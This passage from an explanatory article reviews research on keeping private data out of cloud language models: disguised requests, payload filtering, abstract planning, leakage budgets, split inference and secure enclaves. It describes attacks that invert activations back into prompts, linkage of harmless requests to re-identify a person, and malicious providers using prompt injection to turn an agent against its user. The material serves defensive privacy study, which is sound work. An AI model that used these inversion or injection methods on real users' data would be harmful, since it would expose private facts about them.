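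The cloud model explains how to solve the GPU problem by taking the jobs one at a time, trying each possible allocation and keeping the best result for each number of GPUs used so far. The trusted model has a table that matches jobs to hospitals and GPUs to supplies, and it runs the method on the real figures. In the paper's example, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, have priorities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and share a stock of 10. The method gives them 6, 2 and 2 units, which is the best division if harm grows with the square of the shortage.

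The GPU story hides the hospitals but not that someone is allocating a scarce resource. PriCon hides that too by reformulating the problem as a search for the shortest route through a network with one layer per hospital. Each point in a layer stands for the total number of units given out so far. Each link stands for a possible allocation to the next hospital, and its length is the resulting harm. A route through the totals 0, 6, 8 and 10 means allocations of 6, 2 and 2. The cloud model receives only a question about sending data through a communications network.

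The researchers tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming. They used three smaller models in the trusted role and DeepSeek-V4 Pro in the cloud, then asked the cloud model to guess the original task from everything it had received. The table shows the range across the three smaller models.

| Method | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Rounds of consultation | Tokens per task |
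|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.3–0.4 million |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 8–9 | 2.5–2.9 million |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 36–40 | 11–13 million |
| PriCon, hiding the context | 0% | 31–59% | 6–7 | 2.0 million |
| PriCon, hiding both | 0% | 0% | 7 | 2.3–2.5 million |

Removing private values gave almost no protection against this kind of guessing. Even with 20 decoys, the cloud model often identified the operation, while picking one of the 21 requests at random would find the real one only 5% of the time. Some decoys may have involved the same operation, which would make it easier to guess. When PriCon hid both parts, the right answer was almost never among the cloud model's top five guesses.

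The test may overstate how well PriCon protects requests, because a real provider also knows whose account each request came from. If a health authority with no data centre asks how to share out GPUs, a provider that has heard of PriCon could suspect that the request is disguised.

### Which tasks can be recast

PriCon works only for tasks whose structure still makes sense without the original subject, such as scheduling, budgeting and many programming problems. It does not work for a question about the effects of a particular medicine, because the answer depends on the medicine. The paper suggests using a local knowledge base for such questions. The clinic could disguise the problem of arranging its staff rota, but not its appeal letter, because the stronger model could not argue for ustekinumab in response to a request about GPUs.

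The trusted model must also find a disguise that works, which is difficult for complex tasks, according to the paper. Every method tested, including sending the task openly, solved 100% of the subtasks, so the benchmark can't show whether PriCon's disguises would reduce quality on harder problems.

Another example in the paper makes it unclear how much the cloud model helps. PriCon turns a logic puzzle about five neighbours into a cooking plan, in which each card on a board stands for a partial solution and arrows show the allowed next steps. In the disguised request, the board already leaves out every invalid combination. To use the cloud model's answer, the trusted model has to build that board from the real clues, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. The cloud model provides a general method for searching the board.

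That can still be useful, since all three smaller models failed at these tasks on their own. But as local models improve, they will need less help with standard methods, and the tasks that remain will be harder to disguise.

### Harmless requests that add up

Each of these protections looks at one task at a time, but a provider can keep every request. Suppose Ruth Palmer uses a chatbot herself and her software checks each message separately. With the invented figures from before, and again treating the traits as unrelated, the number of people who fit falls like this:

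| Request | New fact | People who fit everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which foods to avoid | Crohn's disease | 1,360,000 |
| Asks how to swap a shift | School bus driver | 1,360 |
| Asks about retiring at 60 | Aged 58 | 17 |
| Asks for a plumber nearby | Lives in Millbrook | 1 |

No single request identifies her, so a gate that scored each one separately could send all four. Her account links them. The clinic's account is a little safer because it covers many patients, so the provider has to work out which requests belong together. A substitute name that stays the same across requests would let the provider link them. Changing the name each time makes linking harder, but it also stops the stronger model from connecting a follow-up question to the earlier conversation.

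In real data, too, users were easier to match when they had discussed more of the same films. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum with their comments in others, using only the films they discussed. With the method set so that 90% of its proposed matches were right, they correctly matched 3.1% of the users who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

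Ko and colleagues gave a search agent 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006, each with more than 200 queries. They excluded people who had searched for their own names and chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence. They also gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. It correctly named only one person, by combining an employer, a research topic, a role and some dates, none of which would have been enough alone.

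Random noise also protects a value less when it is sent repeatedly. If software adds a new random error to a patient's weight each time, typically about 8 kilograms, averaging 16 requests reduces the typical error to about 2 kilograms. Reusing the same altered figure prevents this, but it gives the provider another way to link the requests. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) examines this choice for the figures in a company's prompts and notes that most earlier work tested only one disguised input at a time.

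Some evidence suggests that new disclosures slow down as an exchange continues. In simulated exchanges between AI agents, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 60% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. But 22% came between the tenth and twentieth, and a late disclosure can matter more than an early one. In Ruth Palmer's case, the last request narrowed the possible people from 17 to 1.

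The gate could record what the provider already knows in the way *CAMP* (2026) does. CAMP lists the personal details in a conversation and raises its estimate of the risk when certain types appear together, such as a location and a salary. In all four of its test scenarios, masking each message separately left the full profile exposed, while CAMP intervened before the combination became identifying. Its list covers only one session, so it would not connect a request for a plumber sent the following week to the earlier messages.

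## Letting the stronger model plan while the trusted model holds the data

In most of the examples so far, the gate checked text that a person had typed or pasted. With AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email and web search, software writes the requests to the stronger model. The software may add facts from a stored profile, earlier tasks and tool output, and the user may never see what is sent.

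Suppose Ruth Palmer asks an assistant on her laptop to find a dentist near home for a toothache. The assistant's small local model passes the search to a cloud model. The laptop also holds her address, date of birth and insurance number, and notes from last week, when the assistant helped her complain about a Crohn's medicine. The local model may send all of this to the cloud model, although she typed only one sentence.

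### Three kinds of over-disclosure

*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such a payload can disclose too much. Prior-task residue is material left over from an earlier task, such as the complaint about the medicine. Task-irrelevant inclusion means sending details that the current step does not use, such as the date of birth. Excessive specificity means sending a relevant fact in more detail than the step needs, such as a full address when the town would do.

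Their program, PrivScope, runs on the user's device and edits each payload before it leaves:

1. It splits the payload into separate facts. It finds known values by comparing the text with the stored profile, finds items such as phone numbers with fixed patterns, and uses a small language parser for symptoms, clinics and preferences.
2. It moves names, contact details, account numbers and payment details into a table that stays on the device.
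3. It asks the local model which of the remaining facts the cloud model needs.
4. It replaces each needed fact with a more general version where one will do.
5. When the cloud model returns a list of options, the local model uses the withheld details to choose one and complete the booking.

In the third step, PrivScope also considers where each fact came from, much as a system with sensitivity labels would. A fact from the current request only has to be useful. A fact from the profile or an earlier task may go out only if the request explicitly depends on it, for example because the user wants to avoid a previous dentist. If PrivScope can't trace a fact to any source, the local model may have guessed it, so the fact stays on the device. Ruth Palmer's payload might change like this:

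| Fact in the draft payload | Origin | What the cloud model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache | Request | Dental problem |
| Street address | Profile, needed for "near home" | Millbrook |
| Insurance number | Profile | Nothing |
| Complaint about a Crohn's medicine | Earlier task | Nothing |
| Nervous about dentists | Unknown | Nothing |

In the fourth step, PrivScope orders versions of each fact from vague to exact. A location, for example, can be a region, a city, a neighbourhood or an address. The ideal choice has the lowest total level of detail, summed across all facts, that still gets a usable answer. Testing for this choice during a real task would mean sending several versions to the provider, so the developers run trials in advance. They start with the vaguest version and record the first level that works.

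The chosen level depends on the type of task and fact, not on how many people share the fact. For example, if the prompt names the user's city, the user could be any of millions of people in a large city but only one of 10,000 in Millbrook.

### Results on 100 medical bookings

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 invented requests for medical appointments, each containing sensitive facts such as a pregnancy or a night shift. Llama 3.2 3B ran on a laptop as the local model. An attacking model read each outgoing payload and tried to recover the private values. The paper calls the attacker's success rate re-identification risk, although recovering an address or a symptom is not the same as identifying the person.

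| | No protection | Presidio | PrivScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private values the attacker recovered | 64.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Tasks that revealed at least one sensitive fact | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Average share of sensitive facts revealed | 81.2% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Usable answers from GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 73% | 82% |
| Usable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 63% | 84% |

PrivScope also cut the share of profile facts that reached the cloud model from 17.7% to 0.0%. Working inside an agent helps here because the agent's software already holds details such as the user's insurance number and can search for those exact strings, whereas a detector reading unfamiliar text must infer which strings are private.

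Most of the remaining disclosure came from the request itself. In 88% of tasks, PrivScope still revealed at least one sensitive fact in its exact form, not counting generalised versions. Some of those facts were probably necessary for the search. The paper also reports that 92% of tasks revealed at least one fact stored from earlier tasks, although on average only 3.3% of stored facts were revealed. That 92% is higher than the 88% for sensitive facts of any kind, so the two rates can't be based on the same list of facts.

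PrivScope improved privacy only slightly over Presidio. Its larger benefit was that the cloud model could still answer. It added about three seconds per payload on the laptop, while Presidio took a fraction of a second.

The study assumes an honest-but-curious provider. It excludes compromised devices, malicious local tools, attacks on the local model, and prompt injection, where a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. Excluding prompt injection is a serious limitation because agents routinely read emails and web pages written by strangers. PrivScope also covers only messages to the cloud model, so it would not stop an agent from giving a booking website too much information.

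### Planning over an abstract copy

PrivScope still sends the cloud model a description of the user's situation. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that description with a list of anonymous objects, each described only by categories from a fixed vocabulary.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to check a program's login code for security problems and compare it with the payment code. The folder also contains live passwords and a history with developers' names. For each file, the cloud model receives a label such as "artifact_17" and the file's type, general role, sensitivity, approximate size and age. It also receives links showing which objects depend on each other, but no file names or free text.

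The cloud model then writes a plan using operations from a fixed list, such as "run a security audit on artifact 1", and local software carries out the plan on the real files. The breadth of these operations affects both quality and privacy. An operation as broad as "process the project" leaves the cloud model nothing to plan, while one as narrow as "read line 42" would let it read a file line by line.

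Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 invented tasks in ten areas, including programming, document review and database work. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by how well its operations matched an expected list. With Kimi K2.5 as the planner, PlanTwin scored 0.808, compared with 0.843 when the planner received everything. The best local-only model scored 0.567. None of the passwords, names or other listed secrets reached the planner, while ordinary redaction missed 16.5% of them.

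The loss was larger with Gemini 3 Flash, whose score fell from 0.832 to 0.689. Kimi's plans scored higher with redacted text (0.887) than with the full text, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. The score also doesn't show whether a plan would work. For the clinic's appeal, a good plan might be to extract the treatment history, compare it with the insurer's rules and draft a letter, but the trusted model would still have to write that letter.

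Categories can identify an object even when they contain no secrets. The researchers gave an attacker 15 candidate files and asked which one matched an abstract entry. Knowing only the file's type, the attacker was right 33.5% of the time. Adding its role raised this to 78.6%, and using all the disclosed fields raised it to 94.1%. With 30 candidates, the attacker was still right more than 88% of the time.

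PlanTwin's answer is a disclosure budget for each object. Every field has a cost, such as 0.5 for the file type, 2 for its role and 3 for a link to another object. If Δₜ(o) is the cost of the new fields disclosed about object o at step t, then

Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δₜ(o) ≤ τ(o)

where τ(o) is the object's limit. Local software refuses any operation that would exceed it. The researchers chose the costs by judgement, and they report no test of the matching attack with the budgets in force. They did measure the effect on planning. Cutting every budget to a quarter lowered the score to 0.513, which is worse than the best local-only model. When they ran the tasks as one long session, the budgets ran out, and the score on programming tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

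### Sub-questions for private records

In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Interaction with Socratic Chain-of-Thought Reasoning…* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a stronger model in the cloud explains how to approach a question before anyone opens the private records. In the paper's example, a user asks, "Why do I keep having fever?" The stronger model receives only this question. It returns sub-questions, such as how often the symptoms occur and whether the user has travelled recently, and a guide to interpreting the answers.

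The user's device searches the private records with these sub-questions. It finds that the fever returns every two days and that the user has recently been to Africa. The local model combines these facts with the guide and suggests malaria. Neither the records nor the final answer goes to the cloud model.

This could help with the clinic's letter. The administrator could ask how to appeal a refusal to pay for ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, and the cloud model might ask whether the condition affects the patient's work. The trusted model would then find the school bus job in the file and add the argument to the letter without disclosing the job to the cloud model. With PAPILLON, the trusted model would have to produce that argument itself.

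The design assumes the question isn't private. But even a question about a recurring fever reveals something about the person asking, so a gate would still have to check it.

Bae and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2 1B as the local model. They used LoCoMo, which has questions about facts from long conversations, and MediQ, which tests medical reasoning. They also had each model write its own sub-questions to see how much of the improvement came from that step alone.

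| Who writes the sub-questions | Who answers | LoCoMo | MediQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Llama 1B | 64.6 | 32.1 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 1B | 82.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 1B | 87.7 | 59.7 |
| Nobody | GPT-4o | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 92.6 | 67.3 |

The paper emphasises that the combined system beat GPT-4o on LoCoMo, but GPT-4o did better still when it also used sub-questions. Llama gained 17.4 of its 23.1 points by writing its own sub-questions. For questions of this kind, giving the trusted model a better procedure may make the provider mostly unnecessary.

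On MediQ, almost all of the improvement came from GPT-4o's medical knowledge. The combined system still scored 22 points below GPT-4o alone, but the small model was only partly responsible, because GPT-4o itself lost 14.5 points when it worked through sub-questions. A larger local model gained less from GPT-4o's help. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.5 to 59.5, about the same score the 1B model reached with that help.

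The records can be stored on a server instead of the user's device. Bae and colleagues did this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Their system searched a million encrypted records in under a second and used a median of 5.8 times the usual storage.

### Splitting up long documents

In Minions, the stronger model also directs the work, but it receives the local model's findings. In *Cost-efficient Collaboration between On-device and Cloud Language Models*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) first had a cloud model chat with a local model about a long document that only the local model could see. This reduced cloud costs by a factor of 30.4 but reached only 87% of the quality of the cloud model working alone. The local model struggled with multi-step instructions and with reasoning over long texts.

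In the improved version, the cloud model breaks the job into simple tasks, and the local model carries them out in parallel on short pieces of the document. The cloud model then combines the results. This version reached 97.9% of the cloud model's quality and cut costs by a factor of 5.7.

The researchers designed Minions to save money, and *Minions* (2025), a post by their Stanford group, Hazy Research, emphasises less reliance on expensive cloud services. Keeping the whole document local reduces what the provider receives, but the findings sent to the provider can still contain the facts the owner wants to hide. If the clinic used Minions on Ruth Palmer's file, the cloud model might request her job and the names of the drugs that had failed, and the local model would send them. Minions could help a privacy system divide work, but the gate would have to check every finding before releasing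 it.

### What comes back from the provider

A malicious provider can use its replies to ask for more private data, give misleading advice, or send instructions that make an agent act against its user. The trusted model is especially vulnerable because its job is to follow the stronger model's plan.

Experiments show that language models are vulnerable to such influence. In the FlowSeal tests, an outsider's invitation made an undefended agent leak private items. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 78 studies that found success rates above 85% for prompt injection. Both results come from attacks through outside content, so they don't measure how often a malicious planning model would succeed.

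Small answers can also together reveal sensitive data. FIDES limits some replies to "yes" or "no", but 20 such replies can identify one of about a million possibilities, such as a six-digit code. *Ask Without Telling* therefore defines privacy over the complete exchange of requests and replies.

PlanTwin's local software accepts only listed operations, removes private details from the results, applies the disclosure budgets and can ask a person to approve a risky step. Together these checks should limit what a malicious planner can extract, but Yu and colleagues didn't test them against one.

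A stricter approach is for the trusted model to get all the help it needs before opening the private data, and then send nothing back. Bae and colleagues' design does this with its sub-questions. In another version, the cloud model writes a program, which the trusted side runs on the private data. The program must have no internet access, because otherwise it could send the data out. In both versions, the trusted side doesn't answer follow-up requests from the provider, so those requests can't extract any data. The provider can still give bad advice, however, and an agent that can send emails might act on it.

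For document searches, the user can check part of the provider's work. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) considers a clinician who searches a provider's library with an encrypted query. A malicious provider could influence a diagnosis by returning a different passage. In the proposed system, the provider commits to a fixed version of its data, then sends each result with a mathematical proof that the clinician's software checks before decrypting the result. The proof shows that the provider ran the search on the committed data, but not that the data are true. No comparable check exists for whether a language model's advice is honest.

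### Writing one answer with two models

Some systems have the two models write an answer together, one token at a time. The trusted model reads the private document, and the cloud model reads only a public view that the user has approved, such as the question. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that the messages between the two models can leak private facts that never appear in the answer.

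In their example, a user asks whether they can transfer $5,000. The trusted model reads the bank statement and drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it." The cloud model checks the draft, rejects it because it hasn't seen the statement, and writes "It depends on your balance." The user sees a harmless answer, but the provider has already received the balance. The researchers tested this design by hiding a random six-digit code in documents and asking for it. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the provider received all six digits in a rejected draft.

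Their alternative, ADLER, lets the provider see only the public view and the answer as it grows. The cloud model predicts the next few tokens and returns the probabilities of its 64 most likely choices at each position. The user's device picks the tokens. If a pick differs from the cloud model's prediction, the device sends back the answer so far, and the cloud model continues from there. The device never sends drafts, rejected tokens or its own probabilities.

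To pick a token, the device combines the cloud model's probabilities with evidence from the private document. In the version that Yuan and colleagues used for arithmetic, the probability of choosing token x is proportional to

p(x) × (q₁(x) ÷ q₀(x))^(aλ)

Here p(x) is the cloud model's probability, with a small amount reserved for tokens outside its list. The local model's probability is q₁(x) with the private document and q₀(x) without it, so their ratio measures how much more likely the document makes that token. The setting a is fixed in advance, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much private evidence the device uses. For questions about documents, ADLER uses another version that moves the result towards the local model's prediction.

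Suppose the next word in the clinic's letter is the name of a drug that failed, and treat each drug name as one token. The cloud model gives azathioprine a probability of 20% and methotrexate 80%. Without the patient's file, the local model gives each 50%. With the file, it gives azathioprine 90% and methotrexate 10%. Dividing the local model's probabilities with the file by those without it gives ratios of 1.8 for azathioprine and 0.2 for methotrexate. If a = 1 and λ = 1, the combined probabilities are about 69% for azathioprine and 31% for methotrexate.

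### A limit in nats

This shift reveals something about the file, so ADLER charges for it. If μ(x) is the combined probability, the charge for one token is

Σ μ(x) × ln(μ(x) ÷ p(x))

added up over all the possible tokens. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. In the drug example, the charge is 0.57 nats. With λ = 0.5, azathioprine's probability would be only 43%, but the charge would fall to 0.13 nats. The device keeps a running total, which the paper calls a leakage ledger, and picks the largest λ that fits the remaining budget. Once the budget runs out, λ is 0 and the device follows the cloud model's probabilities.

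The total budget, β, limits how much the provider can learn, on average, about the private document from everything it receives, beyond what the public view reveals. It also limits the provider's chance of guessing a secret. For a random six-digit code, a budget of 4 nats keeps that chance at or below 34%, compared with one in a million for a blind guess. A budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing for this code, because the whole code contains only 13.8 nats. Keeping the chance at or below 0.1% would require a budget of about 0.006 nats. Budgets add up across answers, so ten answers about the same document at 4 nats each could use 40 nats.

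The limit holds against a malicious provider because the user's device enforces it. The provider could use the public view, its own replies and the final answer to work out every message it receives, so the messages reveal nothing more than the answer does. The device calculates each charge from the probabilities the provider sent. A provider that sends false probabilities can spoil the answer or use up the budget, but it can't raise the limit.

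The guarantee covers the content of the messages but not their timing, which may depend on the private document. It also does not limit what the approved public view reveals or ensure that the answer is correct. A small budget gives a malicious provider more control over the answer, because the device has to follow the provider's probabilities once the budget runs out.

### What the budget costs in quality

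Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on school maths problems with every number hidden from the cloud model. A model with 7 billion parameters served as the cloud model, and one with 0.5 billion ran on the user's side.

| Method | Correct answers | Average charge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, numbers hidden | 2.4% | None |
| Local model alone | 41.0% | None |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 2.4% | 16 |
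| Program from the cloud model, run locally | 69.1% | None |
| ADLER, no limit | 83.4% | 72 |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 91.8% | Everything disclosed |

ADLER doubled the local model's score only when it ran without a limit, and the provider could then read the private numbers in the worked answer. With a budget of 16 nats, it did far worse than the local model alone. The program is the best choice for keeping the numbers private, and its accuracy was still 28 percentage points higher than the local model's. All the recorded programs gave the same results when the researchers reran them without internet access.

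Programs work better for calculations than for letters or questions about documents. On two sets of document questions, ADLER with the smallest local model never significantly beat both the cloud model and the local model working alone. With a local model of 1.5 billion parameters, it did not significantly beat that model alone.

ADLER also requires the service to return the probabilities of many possible tokens and to continue from text that the user supplies, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Yuan and colleagues note that hosted services currently offer only some of the features it needs. Even with full access, the clinic would still need placeholders in the letter for the patient's name and policy number, because the provider sees the whole answer.

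## Splitting the network or securing the hardware

Unlike ADLER, which combines the predictions of two complete models, split inference runs the first layers of a single model on the user's device and the rest on the provider's server.

A language model is a stack of similar layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe a model with n layers, B₁ to Bₙ, of which the device holds the first m. An answer takes three steps:

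1. The device splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. Together these lists form h₀.
2. The device runs its own layers and sends the result, hₘ = Bₘ(…B₂(B₁(h₀))), to the server. These numbers are the activations.
3. The server runs the remaining layers and uses the result to choose the next token of the answer.

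The process repeats for every token. In this version the server chooses each token, so it can read the clinic's finished letter even if it can't read the request. The user also needs a copy of the first layers, so the design works only with open-weight models or models whose providers are willing to release those layers.

### Why activations do not hide the text

Activations don't resemble the input text. In Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, each token becomes 4,096 numbers, and every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes recovering the input as "computationally intractable" for anyone without the model's embeddings. Some steps inside a layer can also give the same output for different inputs, so exact recovery might be impossible.

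In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s) be the activations at the last token of a prompt s. For any two prompts s and s′, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is injective. The proof treats the distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of parameters for which r(s) and r(s′) differ. A model that starts from random values has no chance of landing in the zero-volume set, and they show that ordinary training doesn't move it there.

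The theorem requires that the model has smooth components and starts training from random weights. It doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory and is common on home computers. Rounding could make two prompts collide, though Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

Cryptography uses many injective functions that are very hard to reverse, but language models are easy to reverse because they read from left to right. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so an attacker can try each token in the vocabulary until one produces the observed activations. The attacker then uses that token to find the second one in the same way, and so on. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 3.2 million trials, while trying every possible prompt would take 32,000¹⁰⁰. The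 algorithm, SipIt, needs the activations at every position, which the device sends in split inference.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SipIt on the last layer of GPT-2, a small older model. It recovered all 100 ten-token prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their slower method recovered 97.5% of 200 such prompts. Most errors involved common words that carry little meaning, and words with real content were recovered almost perfectly. A similar attack on the clinic's request might get an "of" wrong but would probably recover "ustekinumab".

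### How ActInv works

Fan and Wang's attack, ActInv, recovers all the tokens at once. It starts with random embeddings ĥ, runs them through a copy of the device's layers and compares the result with the activations that the server received. It then adjusts ĥ to reduce the difference:

minimise distance(Bₘ(…B₂(B₁(ĥ))), hₘ)

After 2,000 rounds of adjustment, ActInv replaces each list of numbers in ĥ with the token whose embedding is closest.

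Fan and Wang tested ActInv on ten models with between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, each with five layers on the device. The test data were general questions and patients' messages to doctors. ActInv recovered between 92.1% and 99.9% of the tokens, and the largest model was no safer than the smaller ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, recovering an average question took about seven minutes on one gaming graphics card.

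The attack assumes that the server has a copy of the layers that run on the user's device. This is realistic, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and a provider that supplied the layers already has them. The assumption fails only if the user changes the local layers and keeps the changes secret.

### Running more layers on the device

Running more layers locally might make the text harder to recover, because each layer transforms it further. Fan and Wang tested this on the smallest of their ten models, Qwen3-0.6B. On general questions, ActInv recovered 98.9% of the tokens with two local layers, 85.5% with five and 69.8% with seven. On the medical messages, it still recovered 75.8% with seven.

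These figures overstate the benefit of depth, because the device also set half of the activations to zero in every run. Depth makes the attacker's search harder but doesn't destroy the information, and SipIt recovered text from GPT-2's last layer. The attacker in Fan and Wang's test knew where the network was split and ran the same number of layers.

A deeper cut, which puts more layers on the device, doesn't affect the quality of the answer, because the same model still produces it. It adds little time on a good graphics card, where Cunningham measured about 3 milliseconds per token for each extra layer. The device's memory limits how deep the cut can be, and a device that could hold most of the layers would hardly need the server.

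### Noise, zeros and PriPert

The device can also alter the activations before sending them, either by adding random noise or by sparsifying them (setting the smallest numbers to zero). Both methods treat all activations alike, although some changes mislead an attacker far more than others. PriPert, Fan and Wang's defence, estimates which changes would push a reconstruction furthest from the true text and uses that estimate to choose which activations to set to zero.

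The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and style, and the table gives the average.

| What the device does | Tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Adds very weak noise (level 0.0001) | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Adds moderate noise (level 0.1) | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Adds strong noise (level 1) | 2.9% | 0.54 |
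| Sets the smallest 50% to zero | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| Sets the smallest 90% to zero | 22.6% | 1.62 |
| Uses PriPert to set 50% to zero | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| Uses PriPert to set 90% to zero | 2.4% | 2.34 |

Random noise strong enough to hide the text also ruined the answers. PriPert did much better, but it took the device 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 1 second for the other two methods.

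The average score understates how much PriPert degrades answers, because an answer can stay clear and fluent while losing its substance. On the medical messages, completeness was 0.85 out of 4 with half of the activations set to zero, compared with 1.64 under very weak noise. The largest model, Qwen3-30B, gave better medical answers with half of the activations set to zero, scoring 2.68 for accuracy and 2.49 for completeness, but ActInv recovered 44% of the tokens. Fan and Wang suggest that medical text is harder to protect because specialised terms have few close neighbours that an attacker could confuse them with. The names of drugs and diseases may therefore be among the tokens that leak.

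PriPert's results also depend on the attacker not adapting well. An attacker who knew about the defence would ignore the zeros and compare only the surviving numbers. Fan and Wang argue that ActInv already does this, because it compares two lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them, a measure they call insensitive to zeros.

That argument is mistaken. Suppose the true activations are (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). The cosine between them is 9 ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.6, so the correct text scores 0.6, while a wrong text with activations (3, 0) scores 1. An attacker who compared only the first number would find that the correct text matches exactly. PriPert leaves the surviving numbers unchanged, so this attacker could test one token at a time, as SipIt does. Fan and Wang tried ActInv and three older attacks on PriPert, but not this one, so the recovery rates in the table are probably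 too low.

Other attack tools already check their guesses in a similar way. The strongest attack in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) lists likely tokens for each position, runs them through the device's layers and keeps the two texts that match best so far.

*SpliTEE* (2026) combines secure hardware with the kind of noise that differential privacy uses, and tests this defense against an attacker who knows about the noise. The attacker recovered 20.7% of the prompt's tokens, and only 12.7% of its guesses were right. Some of those matches may just be common words that unrelated prompts share. GPT-5.4 also failed to restore the prompt from the attacker's output. This is better evidence than a test with an uninformed attacker, though a different informed attack could recover more.

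### Keeping both ends on the device

None of these defences hides the answer if the server generates its tokens. Another design keeps the last layers on the device as well, so the server runs only the middle of the network and returns activations, which the device turns into text.

Cunningham built such a system in February 2026 for ordinary internet connections. In the standard set-up, the device runs the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers and the server runs the rest, so every token needs a round trip to the server. With a network delay of about 80 milliseconds, each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network.

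To make fewer trips to the server, the system guesses several tokens ahead and has the server check them together. This raised the average speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second at the best setting. The output stayed identical if the model always picked its most likely token.

The same graphics card ran all of Mistral 7B locally at about 39 tokens per second. Splitting a model that fits on the device therefore makes it about four times slower and exposes its activations for no benefit, so the design makes sense only for larger models. Cunningham estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 9 gigabytes of memory on the device and produce 8 or 9 tokens per second, or about a minute for a 500-token letter.

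Cunningham also trained a small network to recover tokens from the activations. It recovered 59% of them when two layers on the input side ran locally and 35% when eight did. The network learned from only about 880 examples and processed each token separately, so a more capable attacker would recover more. Results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

The system's privacy depends on the provider not having the local layers, so Cunningham recommends that users fine-tune them (train them further) on their own data. Without this step, the provider could download Mistral 7B and use SipIt or ActInv.

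*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning the user's layers is enough to protect prompts and answers. The attacker had the whole published model but not the fine-tuned layers. To recover an answer, the attacker ran the server's output through the published last layers, which usually differ only slightly from the fine-tuned ones. To recover a prompt, the attacker trained a small network on 50 examples to make a first guess, then adjusted the guess, 50 tokens at a time, until its activations matched those of the real prompt.

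Gu and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases and gives a perfect copy a score of 1. The average for prompts and answers was between 0.80 and 0.99 across three models and three sets of financial, medical and general questions. Keeping both ends local and fine-tuning them normally therefore protected very little.

Their defence, ADMI, trains the local layers to differ greatly from the published ones and to send less information about the prompt. It reduced BLEU to 0.27 in one of nine tests and to below 0.08 in the rest. Answer quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, fell by 1% to 30% in seven of the nine tests. Gu and colleagues warn that the extra computation may make ADMI unsuitable where delay matters.

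ADMI did well against attacks that start from the published layers, which it is designed to defeat. Those tests are weak evidence of how it would do against an attack built around ADMI. The user also has to train the model together with the provider, and the numbers they exchange during training could reveal private examples.

### Letting the model read the text in an enclave

Split inference tries to hide the text from the computer that runs most of the model, while secure hardware lets that computer process the text but prevents its owner from seeing it. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the owner and any other software on the machine see only scrambled data. The clinic could send Ruth Palmer's whole file to a strong model running in an enclave, and the model could use her job in the argument. The answer would be as good as if the clinic had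 sent the file openly.

The clinic needs evidence that it is really talking to an enclave. In 2025, Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, published a protocol for this, developed in the Stanford group behind Minions. It has four steps:

1. **Key exchange.** The device and the enclave agree on a secret key for the session. In the usual method, the device picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the enclave picks b and sends gᵇ. Both can then calculate gᵃᵇ. They use a number system in which nobody can feasibly work back from gᵃ to a, so an eavesdropper can't find the key.
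2. **Attestation.** The device asks for a report that the chips sign with keys that their manufacturers built into them. The report shows that the processor and graphics chip are genuine and sealed. It also contains a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The device compares this with the published value.
3. **Messages.** Both sides encrypt and sign every message and number it, so that nobody can change it or send it again.
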